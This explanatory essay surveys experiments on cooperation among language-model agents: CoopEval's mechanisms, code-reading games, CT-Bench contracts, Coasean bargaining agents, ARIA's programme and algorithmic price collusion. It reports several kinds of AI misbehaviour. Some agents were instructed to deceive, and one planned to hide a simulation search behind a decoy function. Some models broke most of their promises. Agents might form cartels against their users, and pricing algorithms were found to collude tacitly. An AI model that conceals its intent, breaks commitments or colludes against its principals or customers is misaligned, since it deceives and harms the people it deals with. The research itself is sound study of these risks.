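The models played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off:

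- The prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of the earlier 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- A public goods game, in which each of three players has a point to keep or put in a pot. Each point in the pot pays half a point to all three.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the lower bidder gets the lower price plus $2 and the higher bidder gets the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
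- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds.

Without a mechanism, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it usually kept its point. Earlier studies had linked selfish play to models trained to reason at length, but here the models that answer without reasoning also defected. Almost none of the models' explanations mentioned trust or the common good.

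Under repetition, the same two players meet for several rounds. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so a match lasts five rounds on average. The models see the results of the last three rounds. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good. In the prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation earns an average of 5 × 2 = 10 points. Defecting at once earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 7 on average, so a selfish player should cooperate.

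Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved in earlier rounds. A fuller version also shows how that partner's previous partners had behaved, so a player can tell someone who cheated from someone who punished a cheater.

Mediation adds a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone can read. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A earns 2 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If B refuses, A does at least as well by delegating as by refusing, because the mediator will defect for A.

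A contract changes the payoffs by attaching payments to actions. If anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points, the prisoner's dilemma becomes this game, with A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does. The dilemma has gone.

The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves. Each model drafted a proposal, the players voted for every proposal they approved of, and the winning proposal took effect. Even then, no player had to sign the contract or delegate to the mediator.

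Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. If some outcome of a game is better for every player than one of the game's equilibria, then each mechanism has an equilibrium with the payoffs of that better outcome. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if further rounds are likely enough. In three of the mechanisms and the fuller version of reputation, the equilibrium relies only on punishments that players would want to carry out. The proof does not guarantee this for the simpler version of reputation. Universal defection remains an equilibrium in these games under every mechanism, so the theorem is not a basis for preferring one mechanism over another.

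### Equal in theory, unequal in play

The models did much better with some mechanisms than with others. The table shows their payoffs averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
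| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times. The margins of error for mediation and contracts overlap, so their ranking could easily change. The gap between reputation and contracts is much more reliable.

Reputation failed to make the models cooperate reliably. Apart from the two Gemini versions, models free-rode or undercut in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a record to judge. They then cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. More information about past play made the results worse, perhaps because models handle long histories badly. An earlier experiment suggested the opposite tendency in people,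 who gave more when third parties rewarded their generosity.

Contracts did well partly because a group needs only one good draft. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts could make cooperating at least as good for a player as any other choice, whatever the others did. In the trust game, which was harder, 83 per cent of Claude's contracts met this standard or a slightly weaker one, compared with 50 to 67 per cent of the other models' contracts, depending on the model.

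Even a good contract could divide the gains unequally. The non-reasoning Gemini version scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, because other players paid it. Claude averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". The folk theorem allows unequal deals, and here differences in skill or temperament were enough to produce them.

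The last column of the table comes from a simulation of users switching to whichever models score best. All six models start equally common, and the higher scorers gain share over 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, GPT-4o's occasional cooperation lowers its score, so it drops out of the population and the average payoff falls. With contracts, mediation or repetition, models that cooperate reliably with other cooperators gain share, and payoffs approach the maximum.

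The simulation illustrates both the argument about value erosion and a possible remedy, because competition drives out cooperation under one set of rules and rewards it under another. The models did not learn during the simulation. The weaker ones became rarer, including GPT-4o, which sometimes identified the best move but then chose at random to stay unpredictable. No model in the simulation can gain share by corrupting the mediator or abolishing contracts, though a real competitor might try to.

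### Models that write and read code

Tewolde and colleagues left open-source games for later work, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had already tested them in December 2025. They first checked whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. Their test, SPARC, uses 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model reads the code and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then run the program to check the prediction.

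The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. Some models needed to reason step by step to do well. Mistral Small's accuracy, for example, rose from 40 to 80 per cent when it did. The researchers also replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings to check whether models were recognising famous strategies by name, and o4-mini still scored 84 per cent. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

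An error rate of 12 per cent, or about 29 programs in 239, might be tolerable between partners who will meet many times, but it would not be for Fearon's gunslingers. The test is also easier than the real problem in one respect, because the people who wrote these programs weren't trying to fool anyone who read them.

In the next experiment, two agents, both running on the open model Kimi-K2, wrote the programs themselves. For each of ten matches, each agent drafted a plan in English and turned it into a new program. The agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous match, and its own program could read the opponent's current code during the match.

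One game was the prisoner's dilemma, played for ten rounds per match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the other, the coin game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. The researchers gave agents one of three goals, and a second language model classified the programs the agents wrote.

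| Goal | What the agent's programs did | How the agent scored |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise payoff | Mixed attempts to exploit the opponent with defences | Best in the coin game, mixed in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Maximise payoff cooperatively, without deceiving | Mostly defended against exploitation, sometimes copied the opponent, rarely attacked | Lost some points to the other two types, but not many |
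| Maximise payoff, deceiving where useful | Tried to exploit most often, and was the only type to use misleading code with any regularity | Did not clearly outscore its opponents |

All three types generally did best against cooperative agents. This makes cooperative agents good partners, but it also means others could take some advantage of them.

Code that others can read can still be written to mislead them, as one deceptive agent showed in a coin game. The agent worked out that its opponent followed a predictable rule. It planned a program that would simulate the opponent's reply to each possible move and pick the move with the best result. It also planned to hide this search inside a decoy function that looked like a simple rule and didn't mention simulation. The finished program left out the decoy, but it used bland function names and had no comments. A careful reader could still have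 found the search by tracing what the code did.

The agents relied less on reading code than the theory might suggest. Their programs inspected the opponent's code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and drifted towards versions of tit for tat, which needs only the record of past moves. Every agent could see its opponent's code, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the cooperation came from visible code and how much from repeated play.

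Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated selection among the three types. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on where it began, so visible code did not reliably drive out deception.

A smaller experiment was more encouraging and suggested a way round CliqueBot's need for an exact copy. The researchers asked pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The two agents worked separately and did not agree on a text. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, and once both had cooperated in a round, they almost always did so in the next. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat, so similarity may not explain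 all of the cooperation.

### Contracts in code and contracts in English

Contracts in CoopEval could only attach payments to moves in a short game. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a longer game in which one player often has to help before getting anything back.

In the CT-Bench test, two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of red and blue squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of its colour. Red starts with red chips and Blue with blue ones, and each also gets two green chips for the neutral squares. A player whose route crosses the other colour therefore needs help. Finishing earns 20 points, and every chip left over is worth 5. The players can promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but nothing makes them keep the promise.

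Six models played this game, each against a copy of itself. On average, they broke 32 per cent of their promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke about 1 per cent and Qwen-3-30B broke 94 per cent. A smaller or cheaper model may therefore be a much less trustworthy partner, and its owner might not know this.

The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate language model turned the agreement into a short structured list of which player would pay for which square. Both players had to accept this list, and the game made the payments automatically. A player who had no chip left to honour the contract scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary English, and the separate model reread the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move.

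On boards where each player needed exactly two chips from the other, the form of the contract made a large difference:

| Arrangement | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| Contract compiled to code | 79% |
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in English | 46% |

Wyse and colleagues found that contracts in English did poorly because players treated incomplete agreements as complete, not because the wording was vague. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed help with four. Players with coded contracts usually noticed the gap and kept trading, proposing about three further deals per game. Players with English contracts proposed only 1.4. When they refused a trade, they cited the contract as their reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for players with coded contracts. The English contracts left players worse off than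 having no contract.

That result is a concern for anyone who expects AI to negotiate treaties or commercial deals, which are nearly always incomplete. Writing the terms as code helped here partly because the board was small and the players could foresee every move. Wyse and colleagues warn that precise contracts may work less well where people cannot anticipate every outcome.

On other boards, only Red could finish alone, but a deal could still help both players. Suppose Red starts with 16 chips and can finish in six moves. It keeps 10 chips and scores 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 points. Blue is one red chip short and will score nothing. If Red spends one of its chips on that move and Blue promises it 10 of its finishing points, Red ends with 70 − 5 + 10 = 75 and Blue with 75 − 10 = 65. Blue gives up the points only if it finishes, so Red has a reason to help.

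Without contracts, no model found a deal on any of these boards that left both players better off than playing alone. Coded contracts, in which the players promised to cover squares for each other, raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to Red's. In about half of these games, both players promised to cover the same number of squares, although Red, the stronger player, could have asked for more. A stronger party that gains nothing from a contract has no reason to sign another.

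A third kind of contract let players trade finishing points directly, as in the example, and the terms became much more lopsided. On 39 per cent of boards, the agreed terms gave points to only one player. When Red made take-it-or-leave-it offers, it secured an average of 7.4 points more than it promised to give. So models can take advantage of a strong position when the contract makes the potential gain easy to see. As they improve, they may find more deals that benefit both sides, but the weaker side may get a smaller share of the gain.

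### Rules of conduct written in prose

Glass's *Open-Strategy Dictator Game* replaces code with short documents in English, in which each player says how it will treat others. Glass argues that an entrant who received a rival's program today would ask an AI to summarise it, so players might as well exchange the summaries. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and must either split them equally with the recipient or keep them all. The recipient has no say. A language model reads both documents and applies the dictator's rule to the recipient.

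Each of nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, as both dictator and recipient. In the game, a player's first 30 units are worth 3.43 points and the next 30 only 0.68, on the assumption that extra units matter less to someone who already has plenty. A player therefore gains about five times as many points from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so a strategy benefits from sharing with up to five others if that leads one more dictator to share with it.

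The three best strategies were all conditional. Mirror, which treats others as they would treat it, scored 59.06. Cooperation coalition, which shares with cooperators but takes from anyone who is generous to exploiters, scored 59.01. Chivalry, which treats others as they would treat someone who always shares, scored 57.65. The strategy that always shares scored 48.08, and the one that always takes came last with 40.43.

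However, Coalition and Chivalry don't cooperate with each other. Coalition takes from people who always share, because their generosity sustains exploiters. Chivalry defends those people by taking from anyone who would take from them. When the two meet, each treats the other as an offender and takes everything. Each earns 4.11 points over the two rounds, when it could have earned 6.87. Glass describes such a meeting as a clash between "two enforcers of nearly identical moral codes". Countries or companies that both sincerely reward cooperation could come into conflict in the same way over how to treat a third party.

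The results also depend on the assumption that each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before. If the second 30 units were worth exactly as much as the first, sharing would create no surplus, and always taking would do as well as the best conditional strategies. If they were worth more, always taking would do best. This limits the finding in the cases that worry Carlsmith most, where a rival values each additional galaxy as much as the last and so gains nothing from sharing.

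### What the experimenters supplied

These games leave out much of what makes it hard for real rivals to agree. In CoopEval, for example, the prompt lists everyone's payoffs for every combination of moves, so Fearon's problem of private information never arises. Wyse and colleagues list hidden information among the features that future versions should include.

The experimenter's software also enforces the contracts. It observes every move, collects every payment and cannot be bribed. It runs the vote on proposals and makes the winning terms binding on whoever accepts them. Outside the laboratory, courts, banks, auditors and electoral bodies do this work. The scores for contracts therefore show what models can do once such institutions exist, or once some technology can do their job, but are not evidence that models can do without the institutions.

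The results for repetition and unenforced promises are the most relevant to rivals with no common enforcer. In CoopEval, repetition moved models more than half of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. But repetition works only if the victim of a betrayal can still retaliate. The broken promises in CT-Bench may be a better guide to what happens when one side has received its benefit and the other is still waiting.

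Tewolde and colleagues tested general-purpose models playing for points, not agents built specially for these games. A government with a great deal to gain would surely try to build such an agent, which might search for gaps in a contract that a general-purpose model would miss.

Newer models have since replaced nearly all of the players. Glass used some newer models, but only as judges. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions, and when GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 pairings, they agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. This is good evidence that different models interpret the same simple rule in the same way, but little evidence of which rules they would choose for themselves, or whether they would keep a promise that it was against their interests to keep. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) compares commitment mechanisms in simulated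 bank runs, debt renewal and crowdfunding, and reports that their effectiveness varies by setting. CoopEval's ranking of the mechanisms may therefore not hold elsewhere.

Better models would probably write better contracts. The stronger models in CoopEval already gained more from good rules than the weaker ones. Better models might also be better at hiding a hostile plan in innocent-looking code, and none of these experiments shows whether contract writing or concealment will improve faster. The researchers list tests that still need to be done, such as games between different models in CT-Bench, games with people and games with hidden information, but give no dates for them.

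The deals in these experiments also end with the game, so they create no lasting institution. They avoid lock-in only because nobody needed them to last. In CT-Bench, the players settle their contract before the first move and cannot reopen it if the board differs from what they expected. Wyse and colleagues leave renegotiation to future work, so their test can't show whether models could revise a binding agreement without losing the trust that made it useful.

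## Personal agents that bargain over side effects

The contracts in those experiments bound only the players who signed them, but competition also hurts outsiders, such as the neighbours of a factory that undercuts its rivals by not filtering its emissions. Economists call these side effects externalities, and governments usually deal with them through bans, taxes and permits. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, the factory and its neighbours could settle the matter without a regulator.

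Suppose the smoke does $100 of damage to one neighbour's crops, and a filter costs $60. If the law gives the neighbour a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter, because permission to pollute would cost it at least $100. If the law lets the factory pollute, the neighbour can offer it $80 to install the filter, which leaves each of them $20 better off. The air ends up clean under either law, and the law only changes who pays. If the filter cost $150, the smoke would continue under either law, but the neighbour would receive compensation only under the first.

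If the same damage were spread over 1,000 households at ten cents each, the filter would still be worth buying, but nobody would spend an evening organising the neighbours to save ten cents. Coase offered his result as a benchmark for a world without transaction costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI could bring the real world much closer to that benchmark. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains with millions of other agents on their behalf.

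Such bargaining could slow value erosion by making firms pay when they abandon a value. A delivery company that buys cleaner trucks today bears the whole cost, while a rival with old diesels charges less and wins the contracts. If operators had to pay the people who breathe their fumes for every dirty journey, the company with cleaner trucks might be able to charge less than its rival.

### From a preference to a payment

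Krier's main example is a delivery truck and a family whose child has asthma. The family's agent learns from conversations and past choices that they would give up a lot to avoid diesel fumes. It turns that preference into a price and broadcasts a higher charge for driving down their street. When planning its route, the truck's agent compares this charge with the cost of going another way, then either takes the detour or pays a "clean air fee" to the family and their neighbours.

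Suppose that avoiding one truck is worth $2 to the family and ten cents to each of nine other households, so the price of driving through is $2.90. An owner whose truck can go around for $2 sends it around. An owner whose detour would cost $5 pays the $2.90, and the truck drives through. A ban would have stopped the second truck even though its owner was willing to compensate everyone. With no rule at all, the first truck would have driven through and done $2.90 of harm to save its owner $2.

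The price can also change with circumstances. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, the agents drop the charge to zero or even pay her to use the road. Krier recalls that his old neighbourhood in London closed its streets to through traffic at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. Under his scheme, a taxi could pay to cut through. For sums too small to be worth a lawsuit, he would rely on reputation and automated escrow, in which software holds the money until both sides have done their part.

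### Neighbours who name absurd prices

The truck can choose another street, but a developer who wants to put up an ugly building needs this particular site. In Krier's version, the developer must find a price that every homeowner will accept, so each of them can demand a fortune.

Krier's first answer is a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same price if the deal goes through and nothing if it fails. He claims that homeowners therefore do best by entering their true minimum, because exaggerating endangers the deal without increasing their own payment.

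That is true for most members but not all. Suppose the developer would pay up to $50,000 per home, nine owners would each accept $20,000, and the tenth needs $40,000. The lowest common price that satisfies everyone is $40,000. Any of the nine can claim $25,000 without changing that price. But if the tenth owner claims $48,000 and the developer agrees, she gets an extra $8,000, and so does everyone else. The risk may be worth taking if she has a good idea of the developer's budget.

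Krier adds two safeguards. The first follows the Harberger tax, under which owners regularly pay a percentage of the value they declare. At 1 per cent a year, someone who declares $10 million to block a building owes $100,000 a year, while someone who declares $40,000 owes $400. The second requires any group that vetoes a project to compensate people who lose out, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. Agents acting for those tenants would calculate the loss and claim it.

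These safeguards would probably work better than the club, but they are no longer voluntary. Somebody has to collect the tax from owners who never agreed to it, and a homeowner who must compensate others for refusing no longer has an unconditional right to refuse. Krier's solution to holdouts therefore depends on a public authority that can tax and redefine property rights.

### New costs in place of the old ones

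In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues study how markets change when AI agents lower transaction costs. They are economists at American universities, and one also works for Amazon. Much of the cost of using markets is human labour: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. Agents could do all of this for very little money. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and, because its time costs almost nothing, start them far in advance. The economists' example is haggling in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027.

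Agents could also make better market rules practical. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Everyone has to rank all their options, and few people could rank thousands of jobs. An agent could infer a person's ranking from a conversation.

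But when making deals takes less effort, people try to make more of them, and the people they approach have to handle the extra volume. AI already lets applicants send out customised job applications in bulk, which overwhelms employers and makes it harder to pick the right person. An application used to show that the applicant cared enough to write it, but it no longer does when AI writes it. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to restore some of the lost friction by charging for posts, messages or listings. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for each visit.

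Sellers may also fight back by making their prices harder to compare. The internet has largely failed to make the price of a given product the same everywhere, though many economists expected it to. Where products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because buyers find something closer to their taste and shop around less. Fake identities are another problem. On Krier's street, one resident could register fifty imaginary neighbours with asthma and collect a fee for each. Preventing this requires either a government identity scheme or something like the World Foundation's iris scans, which are meant to show that each account belongs to a different person.

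Whom the agent works for matters too. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish people's own agents from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors and may program to favour itself. They conclude that only evidence can settle whether people will be better off overall.

### What remains when talking is free

Even if bargaining took no time, effort or money and every identity were real, some worthwhile deals would still fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this for two people who might trade a single item, when each privately knows what it is worth to them and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both. No voluntary arrangement can then ensure, without an outside subsidy, that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, treats the result as a serious obstacle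 for real negotiations, and gives patent portfolios, labour contracts and international agreements as examples of complicated bargains.

In the standard illustration, the item is worth v to the buyer and c to the seller, and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. On Krier's street, v would be what the truck saves by driving through and c the harm to the residents. A trade is worthwhile when v exceeds c, which happens half the time, and the gain is then v − c. The probability density of a gain of size d is 1 − d, so if every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, or 1/6.

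The obstacle is that people must be paid to be honest about their values. A buyer can pretend to value the item less in the hope of a lower price. Suppose every worthwhile trade takes place, so that a buyer with value v trades with probability v. As v rises, the buyer's expected profit must rise at a rate of v, or the buyer would do better to copy someone with a lower value. Starting from zero, the profit reaches v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives the seller an average of 1/6. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

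Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail. In one simple procedure, each side submits a sealed offer, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer tends to offer less than the deal's value to them, v, and the seller tends to ask for more than their cost, c. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.45, the buyer offers about 0.48 and the seller asks for 0.55, so they miss a deal that would have gained them 0.15 in total. They trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Writing d for v − c, integrating d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1 gives an average gain of 9/64, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no self-financing arrangement can do better in this case.

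| | Every worthwhile trade | Best self-financing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade happens when | v exceeds c | v exceeds c by at least 1/4 |
| Share of encounters that end in a trade | 50% | 28% |
| Average gain | 1/6 (0.167) | 9/64 (0.141) |

The two sides abandon 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but they lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gain because those trades are mostly the less valuable ones. The loss occurs because each side knows things it has reason to hide, so an agent that thinks faster or writes better offers can't recover it.

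The theorem doesn't apply if both sides know from the start that the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, because they can then trade at a fixed price between the two. The loss also shrinks in markets with many buyers and sellers, so a city with plenty of trucks and parallel streets should do better than two people haggling. There is no such market for a developer who needs one particular site, or for two states disputing one territory.

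Private information also undermines Coase's claim that starting rights don't affect what happens to the smoke. McKelvey and Page (2000) found in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* that when private gains and losses follow a uniform distribution, even the most efficient arrangement favours the status quo. In the example above, a truck that must buy permission drives through only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If the truck has the right to pass and the residents must pay it to stay away, it stays away only if c exceeds v by at least 1/4. When v and c differ by less than 1/4, as they do in 44 per cent of cases, whoever starts with the right keeps it.

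### Proving what a deal is worth

The theorem assumes that neither side can prove its valuation to the other. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* drops that assumption. If the buyer can prove that v is 0.6 and the seller can prove that c is 0.45, the price can depend on the true figures. Neither side has to be paid to be honest, because neither can lie. They can agree in advance to split every gain equally, which here means trading at 0.525.

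People may still refuse to disclose, sometimes with good reason. In one of the paper's examples, a country could avoid a war by letting foreign inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point and could use it for a surprise attack, so the country keeps them out and the war happens. Conditional disclosure releases the secret only to a rival whose program has already committed to the agreed settlement and will make the same disclosure in return. A rival that submits any other program learns nothing and is punished. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for conditional disclosure, under which every efficient outcome that gives each player at least their minimum payoff can be an equilibrium.

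The devices work only if each side can prove private facts, show that the program it discloses is the one that will act, and disclose that program without giving away its secrets. One proposal is to put copies of the two AI systems in a sealed environment that erases itself if either copy tries to leak something. Developers would also have to coordinate closely enough for one company's system to understand another's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have these abilities, and they give no date by which any might.

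Some private facts are also much easier to prove than others. A trucking company can document its fuel costs and the length of a detour. A medical record can prove that a child has asthma, but not that her parents would refuse $1.50 to let a truck pass and accept $2. Their agent could disclose its model of their preferences, but they may have spent months exaggerating to it how much trucks bother them. Disclosure looks more promising for military strength or production costs than for the everyday likes and dislikes at the centre of Krier's proposal.

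Verification would also put pressure on people who value their privacy. Economists have found that when people can prove favourable facts about themselves, others will, under a range of conditions, assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. A family that declined to share its medical records might get the same price as a family with no health problems to report.

### Who starts with the rights, and who can pay

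Krier accepts that bargaining can't decide whether people begin with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He would start from the rights courts have built up over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics, though he thinks it has become slow and captured. Agents might improve it by representing each citizen's views continuously instead of once every few years.

The harder objection is that the payment people will accept depends on their wealth. Suppose two families suffer equally from the same fumes. The richer one wouldn't accept less than $20 for each truck, while the poorer one, which is behind on the rent, would take $1. The trucks will go past the poorer family. It gets paid and prefers the money to clean air, but the pollution still collects where people are poorest. If the trucks have the right to pass without paying, the poorer family has to pay them to stay away and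 probably can't afford to.

Krier concedes that outcomes depend on wealth. He suggests publicly funded agents for people who can't afford one, perhaps through vouchers, along with extra computing credits for important decisions. He expects the cost of a good agent to fall towards zero, and observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Shahidi and colleagues are less sure, because if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price may rise with the stakes. However, they expect the advantage from extra computing power to diminish. Even if a free agent negotiates better for the poorer family, the family still has no more money to bargain with.

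Krier would also settle some matters by equal votes instead of payments, such as the character of a neighbourhood. Yet he later lets the developer pay the homeowners to give it up. Someone has to decide which issues go to a vote and which can be settled by payment, and that decision is worth a lot of money to some of the people involved.

People with political power pose a different problem, which Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Under a political version of Coase's theorem, citizens would pay a bad ruler to govern well. Suppose a ruler makes $20 million a year from a monopoly that costs everyone else $100 million. The citizens could pay him $50 million to give it up, and both sides would gain. But if he keeps his power, he can take the money and restore the monopoly next year. If he gives up his power first, the citizens no longer have to pay. No court has authority over the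 ruler to enforce the bargain, so this is Fearon's commitment problem inside a single country.

Krier answers that open prices and automated audits would make theft and bribery easier to see and so more politically damaging. That would help where voters, judges or rivals can act on what they see, but a ruler who controls the courts and the army can ignore the audits. The same weakness limits such bargains between states, which Krier mentions only as a distant possibility.

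Krier says the state must survive. If a trucking company agrees to a clean air fee and then refuses to pay it, a court must be able to force it to. Krier also leaves property rights, contract law, criminal justice and constitutional rights to the state. An agent can't bargain with someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen, just as A couldn't bargain with Carlsmith's locust. Krier wants the state to ban anything that could cause a catastrophe, including any new discovery that might let one person threaten civilisation. The bargaining system therefore doesn't cover the rivals who would most need restraining.

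Within those limits, the proposal avoids lock-in better than most. Noise limits and road charges would adjust continuously to what people want. Krier would keep basic property rights and contract enforcement stable, because nobody would invest if these were always up for renegotiation. Elected legislatures could still change them.

### Trial markets and the British programme

Agents of this kind have done some bargaining, mostly in simulated markets. In 2025, Microsoft Research built one called Magentic Marketplace, in which some agents shopped for up to 100 customers and others sold for up to 300 competing businesses. A customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages and proposals with them, and paid the one it chose. With ideal search results, the strongest models came close to the best possible outcome, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also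 strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying quickly as from offering better quality.

Newer models may be less hasty. Still, Krier expects competition to drive out agents and businesses that serve people badly, whereas in this market it would have rewarded the fastest businesses. The test was also easier than Krier's street example, because the sales harmed no third party. Training agents better for negotiation won't necessarily fix this. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained by trial and error failed to reach agreement with people more often than one that imitated human negotiators.

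The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is now paying for some of the missing technology. *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA's plan for the programme, uses Krier's example of the delivery truck to note that nobody would draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution. The programme leaves it to the industry to make agents intelligent and loyal to their users, and concentrates on letting agents make secure deals with strangers who may try to cheat them. Its planned tools would help an agent work out what its user wants kept private, negotiate shared rules, choose or design the cryptography to enforce them, and report back in a form the user can check. One intended use is to prove that a lender has deleted a borrower's financial records after making its decision.

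The programme has a budget of £49.8 million over three years. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) sets aside about £10 million of this for an Arena, where agents will compete at useful tasks while other teams try to make them break their security rules. It provisionally offers £250,000 in prizes each quarter and £1 million for each season's winner. The rest of the programme funds open-source tools and basic research, including three research centres.

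The request scheduled a prototype for May and June 2026, public testing from July to September and a launch in October. ARIA now expects the Arena to open in early 2027, as a physical space in Britain where agents run small businesses that trade, operate machines and sell real products. The plan lists working demonstrations and adoption by industry as signs of success by the programme's end, which would be around 2029. It sets no date for a system on the scale Krier describes. ARIA says much of the cryptography isn't yet practical for many applications, and that secure hardware works today but offers weaker guarantees.

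Krier expects people to use agents first for small matters, such as agreeing on an office temperature or dividing household chores, and then for planning disputes once they trust them. Even in the small cases, agents would learn to find partners, make private deals and keep them. One of the unsolved safety problems ARIA lists is that agents with these skills might form cartels against the people they are supposed to serve.

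## Pricing algorithms that cooperate against customers

Software that sets prices gives the clearest evidence so far of how machines might form cartels, which are groups of sellers that keep prices high instead of competing. Sellers who compete on price are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a cartel lets them escape it at their customers' expense. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between rivals, but learning algorithms can arrive at high prices without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion.

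### Why neither seller cuts its price

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied this in a simple simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to supply, and there are 100 potential customers in each period. If each seller picks its most profitable price for that period given what the other charges, both charge about $1.47 and each makes a profit of about $22. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92 and make a profit of about $34 on each.

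Suppose both sellers charge $1.92. Either could cut its price to $1.66, take many of the other's customers and earn about $41, a gain of $7. But if the other seller responds with its own cut and both charge $1.47 for even one period, that period costs the first seller more than $11. A seller that expects this response keeps its price at $1.92, even if the two have never communicated.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether software could learn this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm keeps a score for each price it might charge in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, that makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each period the algorithm updates one of them:

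new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this period + 0.95 × best score available next period)

The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and 0.95 makes future profits count slightly less than present ones. The algorithm tries prices at random at first, then relies more and more on its scores. A price cut that earns $41 now but leads to a period of low prices eventually scores lower than a price that keeps profits near $34.

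Across a wide range of settings, the algorithms captured 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopolist would make. In the setting Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the figure was 85 per cent with two sellers, 64 with three and 56 with four. Early laboratory experiments with people rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, though some later experiments did find it.

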